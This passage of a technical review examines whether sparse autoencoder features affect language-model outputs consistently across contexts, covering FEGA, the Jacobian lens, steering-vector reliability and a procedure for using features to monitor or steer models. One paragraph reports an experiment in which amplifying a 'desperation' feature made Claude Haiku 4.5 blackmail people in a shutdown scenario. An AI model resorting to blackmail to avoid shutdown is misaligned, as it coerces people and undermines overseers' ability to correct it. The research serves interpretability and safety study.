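The diffuse result therefore mainly confirms that a feature which helps with many answers can't be used to select one of them. This matters to anyone who hopes to use such a feature to produce a particular word. The result provides little evidence about whether the features are unreliable.

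The selection rule makes a single consistent direction much less likely, though still possible. A feature active on nearly every example could have had a consistent direction by promoting something the answers share, such as a capital letter or a leading space. Three features did pass the test. The rule also weakens the comparison with value-like features. A feature for France is presumably active mostly on prompts about France, where the likely answers are similar, so the two groups differ in the variety of their contexts as well as in what the features do.

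A fairer comparison would, for both kinds of feature, keep the correct answer fixed while changing the wording and the examples. Another option is to order the logit changes by each answer's role in the prompt, so that the first number is the change in the correct answer's logit, the second is the change in the main wrong answer's logit, and so on. A feature that always supports the correct answer would then have the same effect in every context.

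Some evidence suggests that pointer-like features would look more consistent this way. When Hoang and colleagues removed all 20 features selected for the made-up rules in the Matryoshka SAE, accuracy fell from 100 to 17.9 per cent. Removing random features of similar frequency and strength reduced it only to 92.1 per cent. As a group, the selected features therefore support the correct answer across a wide range of answers. But the test removed them together, so it doesn't show that any one of them helps consistently. The researchers used the random features only as a control for accuracy. Putting them through FEGA as well would have shown whether frequently active features are usually diffuse, whatever their function.

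### What the undefined features allow

Two thirds of the 239 pointer-like features have undefined geometry. Of the other 80, which received a label, 74 (92.5 per cent) are diffuse. The share among all 239 could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the undefined features are diffuse, to 97 per cent, if all of them are. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their claims about labelled features to the others.

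FEGA tested the undefined features for a single direction and they failed, so they can be counted among the features without one by the 0.8 standard, but this doesn't show that their effects are random. Some may have a substantial shared direction with a good deal of variation around it, and a concentration score of perhaps 0.6 or 0.7. The published counts don't separate these from features whose effects have nothing in common, although the difference matters a great deal in practice. Reporting every feature's concentration score would largely solve this.

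Another problem with discarding the size of each effect is that weak effects count as much as strong ones. Suppose removing a feature has an effect of size 10 in the same direction in three contexts, and an effect of size 0.01 in the opposite direction in a fourth. The concentration score for the first three contexts is 1, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0. FEGA reports variation in size separately, but doesn't use it to choose the main label.

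Very weak effects may also be partly rounding error. FEGA keeps any effect with a size above $10^{-12}$, but in the validation runs the model used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a feature barely affects the output, the differences between two runs could come mostly from rounding, which would make their directions inconsistent. Repeating the analysis in higher precision, or ignoring effects below a realistic noise level, would show how many of the diffuse and undefined labels remain.

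### Consistent in the middle layers, scattered at the output

FEGA measures only the final logits, after everything between layer 12 and the output has responded to the change. A feature could have the same effect on nearby layers in every context and still produce different words, if later layers use it to retrieve information from the prompt. Hoang and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test successive layers.

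Research on how models look things up makes it plausible that the same signal can have different effects in different contexts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes copying the residual stream at one token from one run into another in vision-language models. Copying it at layers 23 to 29 transferred a pointer, meaning information about which item to choose, and this determined the answer in up to 78.6 per cent of cases. The copy transferred the letter that the first run was about to give only from layer 30 onwards. Before layer 30, the same signal can lead to different letters, depending on which letter belongs to the chosen item in the new prompt.

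The reverse test keeps the pointer the same and changes its surroundings. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) left a pointer alone but swapped the information it matches at two earlier words. The model then fetched the other word, so it would answer "beer" instead of "coffee". A pointer can also fail completely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in pointers to a word that didn't appear in the prompt, the model used the item's position in the list instead.

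The effect of signals like these is consistent across contexts when described as "choose the third item", but not when described as "raise the logit of *coffee*". However, the experiments patched much larger parts of the model's state than a single SAE feature, so they don't show that the diffuse features in Gemma-2-2B work this way.

Running FEGA at each layer would help, but the scores could be misleading. At layer 12, every feature scores exactly 1, because removing a feature always subtracts the same direction. The residual stream carries that change forward, so the score would stay high for several layers even if the heads and MLP blocks there reacted differently in every context. Measuring only what the later components add to the residual stream in response would be more informative. If their responses are consistent across contexts until some layer, where they start to differ, the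 heads in that layer are good candidates for performing the lookup.

### Directions with more consistent effects

The features that Hoang and colleagues studied came from two particular searches, and other ways of choosing directions give more consistent effects. One is the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in one layer's activations change the final layer's. On a single prompt, this matrix reflects both what a direction generally makes the model likely to say and how the model uses that direction in that prompt. The researchers average the matrix over 1,000 prompts to isolate the general part.

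The average can mislead, because it doesn't have to resemble the Jacobian of any one prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examined which directions survive the averaging. Part of the answer is *context coherence*, which they define for a direction $v$ as

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c\, G_c v \rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert G_c v \rVert}$$

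where $G_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$, averaged over later token positions. The top of the fraction is the length of the average response, and the bottom is the average length of the responses. If the response is (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the average is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71, so the coherence is 0.71. If the responses are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel and the coherence is 0.

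In four open models, the directions found by the Jacobian lens were more coherent on new text than random directions were. This qualifies FEGA's results by showing that researchers can find directions with relatively consistent effects. But the lens favours such directions by design. Its leading direction has the largest product of context coherence, consistency across token positions and average strength. These directions therefore aren't typical of a model's activity. Ostrow and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiments, the parts of the activations that the lens describes never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. The two measures also aren't interchangeable, because the Jacobian describes the effects of very small changes, while FEGA removes a feature completely.

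A small experiment in the same paper suggests one way consistent directions could arise. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which one token could reverse the meaning of the next. When reversals happened half the time, an ideal predictor's responses to the ambiguous token would cancel out, giving a coherence of 0. The trained transformers' coherence was much higher. They may have learned to resolve the ambiguity early and pass on a signal that means the same thing in every context.

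### One token or the whole vocabulary

Whether an effect counts as consistent also depends on how much of the output the researcher looks at. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, and checked only whether removing these features lowered that word's logit. Removing them lowered it by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 combinations of SAE and layer they tested.

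These results are compatible with FEGA's. Suppose removing a feature always lowers one token's logit by 1, and also changes the other tokens' logits by a vector of length 3 whose direction is unrelated from one context to the next. The similarity between any two effects is then 1 / (1 + 9), so the concentration score is 0.1. FEGA would find no single direction, even though the feature's effect on that one token is the same in every context.

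The evidence for single-token features is also limited. Cho and colleagues ablated only features whose directions closely matched a token's embedding, which makes an effect on that token more likely. They also averaged over many features in each layer, so their result doesn't show that any one feature behaves the same way in every context. Most of the effects were small. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the word's logit by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.52 for numbers.

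The results also depended on the SAE. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, which suggests other parts of the model made up for the missing feature. A feature from a different SAE can represent the same word and be much harder to replace, so the result of a consistency test on one SAE may not hold for another, even with the same model and prompts.

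## Predicting a feature's effect before intervening

A consistency test covers only the contexts that someone thought to include, and testing every feature would take a lot of computation. Before intervening, researchers can use four kinds of evidence to help them choose which features to test and on which prompts.

| Evidence | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | When the feature fires | What changes when it fires |
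| Tokens it directly promotes | The straight route from the feature to the output | Effects through later features and attention |
| Downstream connections | Which later features it usually feeds | Whether those features matter on the prompt in question |
| Trace on the target prompt | What the feature contributed on that prompt | Other prompts, and the response to a large change |

Most descriptions of features are based on the evidence in the top two rows, but two features that look almost the same on that evidence can have different effects.

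### Two features for green

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's research. On the prompt "What is the color of grass?", two cross-layer transcoder features, A and B, fire on the same token. Both directly promote words for green, and the texts that activate them most strongly are about the colour green in computer code. Inhibiting B changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting A changes nothing.

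The researchers then listed the later features that Features A and B each feed, ranked by TWERA, which weights fixed connections by how often the two features are active together. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". Feature A feeds features for hex codes, strings such as 00FF00 that specify colours on web pages. If that is its main role, inhibiting it should affect the model's answer when someone asks for the hex value of green. Doing so changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

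The hex result is more impressive because Goel and colleagues used the connections to come up with the prompt before testing it. They don't report how inhibiting Feature B affects the hex answer, so the two features may not be completely separate.

They also tried the method on several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed features for discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying any of the others had no effect.

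### How much the connections help

To see whether this works beyond a few examples, Goel and colleagues assembled 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers scored each ranking by where the right one came:

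$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means the right feature came first every time, and 1 means it always came last. Random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
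| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating texts, the model did little better than chance. Downstream features helped considerably more than promoted tokens, but the improvement was still modest. In a group of four, these scores correspond to an average rank of 2.37 with activating texts alone and 2.07 with all the information, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

Ten groups is also a very small sample. The model ranked each group six to ten times with the features in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't add new groups. If the right feature in one group had moved from last place to first, the average would have fallen by about 0.1, more than the improvement from adding downstream features. Each group also contained exactly one feature that worked, whereas someone auditing a model may face a set with none or several. Anthropic published the result as a preliminary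 experiment and asked readers to treat it like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Input features and output features

The poor showing of activating texts fits earlier work on steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly push the model towards particular words. They begin with the 20 tokens that a feature most directly promotes, a set they call $\ell$. If $T$ is the set of tokens that activate the feature most strongly, the input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

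$$S_{in} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-placed token in $\ell$. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the rise in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The bracketed term is close to one for any token near the top, so the score is mostly the probability that the feature gives to one of its own words. Calculating the score requires an intervention, but only one run on one prompt.

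A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and directly promotes versions of it. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately has no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

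In both Gemma models studied, features in the first half of the network tended to be input features, and features in the last third tended to be output features. Features in between often had low input and output scores, and it is hard to tell from either score what those features do.

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering, though the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times) at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times) at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the benchmark's original figures, which were lower than their own unfiltered ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

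The output score also comes from one neutral context, so a feature that promotes "hair" after "In my experience," could have a different effect in the middle of a medical question.

### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Researchers can learn more about a feature without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares the direction $e_i$ that feature $i$ reads and the direction $d_i$ it writes with four sets of the model's own weights:

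$$e_i W_E^\top, \qquad N(d_i)\, W_U, \qquad N(d_i)\, W_Q^h, \qquad N(d_i)\, W_K^h$$

$N$ stands for normalisation. The product with the embedding matrix $W_E$ shows which input tokens activate the feature, and the product with the unembedding matrix $W_U$ shows which output tokens it promotes. The last two products show how the feature changes the query of head $h$ in the next layer and how strongly that head attends to the feature.

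Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models meet the paper's criteria for promoting a coherent set of tokens. The figure depends on thresholds the researchers chose after inspecting examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. For many features, the list of directly promoted tokens is nearly meaningless because the feature acts on later layers, not directly on the output.

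A coherent list predicts that removing the feature will have a larger effect on its top token. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed that token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparable feature without one changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. But the researchers tested each feature on the text that activates it most strongly and measured only the size of the change, so the results don't show how the feature behaves on a typical prompt or whether removing it raises or lowers the logit.

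The attention measures complement TWERA, which covers only connections at a single token position. On the query side, features identified from the weights as attention specialists typically had at least 43 times as large an effect on the relevant head as matched features did, and on the key side, 9 times. However, these measures cover only the next layer, while a feature's output can reach heads much later in the model.

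### What a trace adds

An attribution graph for the target prompt comes closest to predicting a feature's effect, since it shows whether the feature's contribution reached the output on that prompt. Anthropic's ranking test didn't include attribution graphs in any condition, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked better than a list of downstream features.

A trace can still be misleading about the effect of a large intervention. Suppose two features each contribute 3 to a later feature that fires when its input is above 2. The graph attributes half the input to each, but removing either one leaves an input of 3, so the later feature still fires. Steering also often activates a feature that was inactive on the prompt, so there is no contribution to trace. Downstream connections are more useful in that case because they show what the feature affects when it is active elsewhere.

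### When steering reverses

Evidence about how often steering goes wrong comes mostly from studies of *steering vectors*. Researchers make a steering vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on examples with and without some behaviour, then steer the model by adding the vector to the residual stream. A steering vector usually combines many features, so these results are only a rough guide to steering with a single feature.

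Early studies tended to report average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, instead measured the effect on each prompt. They used 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as willingness to accept correction, and varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts. One trivial cause was that some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples.

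Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering Llama 2 7B made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. This didn't always change the answer the model gave. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering, but only with labelled examples.

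A direction that detects a concept well can still suppress that concept when added to the model's activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies such directions in 15 combinations of model and concept. Someone who chose one of them for its detection accuracy would get the sign of its effect wrong.

SAE features have similar problems. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They discarded features that mostly tracked the question's format, and chose among the rest partly by looking at which tokens each feature directly promotes. Steering with the selected features shifted the model's preferences more than steering with random active features did, but it rarely corrected an answer. Whether a feature helped or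 hurt could also change when the researchers reworded the template or reordered the options. Since these edits don't change the question's meaning, a prediction that holds for one format needs to be checked in others.

An average can hide these differences between prompts. For example, if steering raises the intended answer's logit by 2 on 80 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 20, the mean change is still +1.4.

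### Predicting reliability from cheap statistics

Some recent work tries to predict how well steering will work from statistics that take very little compute to calculate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept aligns with a model's output layer, and reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between this alignment and the largest steering effect across five models. Some concepts were present in the model but not aligned with the output, and steering towards them had no effect. This distinction is much like the one between input and output features.

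How crowded a feature's neighbourhood is may also help predict its effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features whose directions lie close to many others need less amplification to make a model refuse more requests. The rank correlation reached −0.55 in one setting but disappeared at a late layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is that amplifying a crowded feature also activates its neighbours. If so, features that are easier to steer with may also be less specific.

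These studies predict average effects, whereas Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, predicts how consistently 300 features in each of four models would change the logits across contexts. The predictions' correlations with measured consistency ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. They were less useful for choosing features. On new text, features predicted to be consistent were more consistent than those predicted to be inconsistent in GPT-2 small (0.61 against 0.54) and Pythia-70M (0.88 against 0.80), but there was no reliable difference in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. However, in Llama, the features predicted to be consistent disturbed fewer other features for the same effect on the output.

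The consistency score in that final test ignores sign, so a feature that pushes the logits one way on 70 prompts and exactly the opposite way on 30 would get a perfect score of 1. The most informative statistic was crowding in GPT-2 and the size of the encoder direction in Gemma. For now, these statistics are more useful for choosing which features to test first than for deciding which ones to trust.

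### Strength changes what the test means

A prediction also has to specify the strength of the intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating texts suggest that it produces disclaimers that the model is an AI. As they amplified the feature, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5 per cent to none, although the activating texts would have predicted an increase. At an intermediate strength, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, but a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B was much cleaner.

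Combining interventions can also have effects that single tests don't predict. In the same Qwen model, suppressing three related features together filled recipes and repair instructions with placeholder words, although suppressing any one of the three left the text intact.

Strong steering may not reveal how the model normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a published Gemma-2-2B feature that responds to unfamiliar people, films and places. Steering with it from the name to the end of the prompt raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent. When they changed the feature only at the name, setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pushing it beyond any value seen on the test questions raised the share by 12 points.

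They also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. If $\Delta$ is the natural difference in how often the model declines, they calculated

$$\rho_{install} = \frac{\text{rise after copying the unknown value into known questions}}{\Delta}$$

and the corresponding fraction for copying values the other way. The results were 0.12 and 0.07, again indistinguishable from zero. For 147 of the subject-verb agreement features that Marks and colleagues had labelled in Pythia-70M, both fractions were about 0.95, so the method can detect features that matter.

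The two fractions can also differ widely. A direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown subjects scored 0.89 when installed and 0.07 when removed. Adding the signal is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it at that one position has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. Anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour should therefore test removal, even if amplification has worked.

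### A procedure for relying on a feature

The following steps suit someone who wants to use a feature to monitor a model or to change its behaviour.

1. **State the range of contexts.** List the tasks, languages, formats and prompt lengths the feature has to handle, along with the intended effect and the strength of any intervention. "Reduces refusals" is too vague to test. "Lowers the refusal rate on English medical questions, with or without a system prompt" is specific enough.

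2. **Sample that range.** Include prompts where the feature is weak or silent as well as those where it fires strongly. Make some pairs that differ only in wording or answer order, since these are the cheapest way to expose a dependence on format. Set at least half the sample aside before looking at any results.

3. **Inspect the downstream connections.** Read them together with the activating texts and promoted tokens, and check the attention measures if the feature seems to have no clear output. Then write down the expected direction of the effect, one kind of prompt where the feature should matter and one where it shouldn't. For Feature A, those would have been the hex question and the grass question.

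4. **Trace several prompts.** Choose them from different parts of the range, and check that the tracing tool is about equally accurate on all of them. If the feature reaches the output by different routes, treat those groups of prompts separately from here on.

5. **Intervene on the held-out prompts.** Use several strengths, including values the feature takes naturally, and test removal and amplification separately. Compare the results with those for similar active features and for random directions that disturb the model by the same amount. Check the text for collapsing vocabulary as well as for loops, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard detectors missed answers with a third of the normal variety of words.

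6. **Report the spread and the reversals.** Give the mean effect, the range across prompts and the share that moved the wrong way, separately for each kind of context. Include the number of prompts. Seeing no reversals in 60 independent prompts is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300.

If a feature is used only for monitoring, the equivalent of step 6 is to report missed cases and false alarms in each kind of context. A feature can be a good detector without influencing the model's behavior. For example, the feature for unfamiliar subjects distinguishes them from familiar ones reasonably well, even though it seems to have little effect on whether the model answers.
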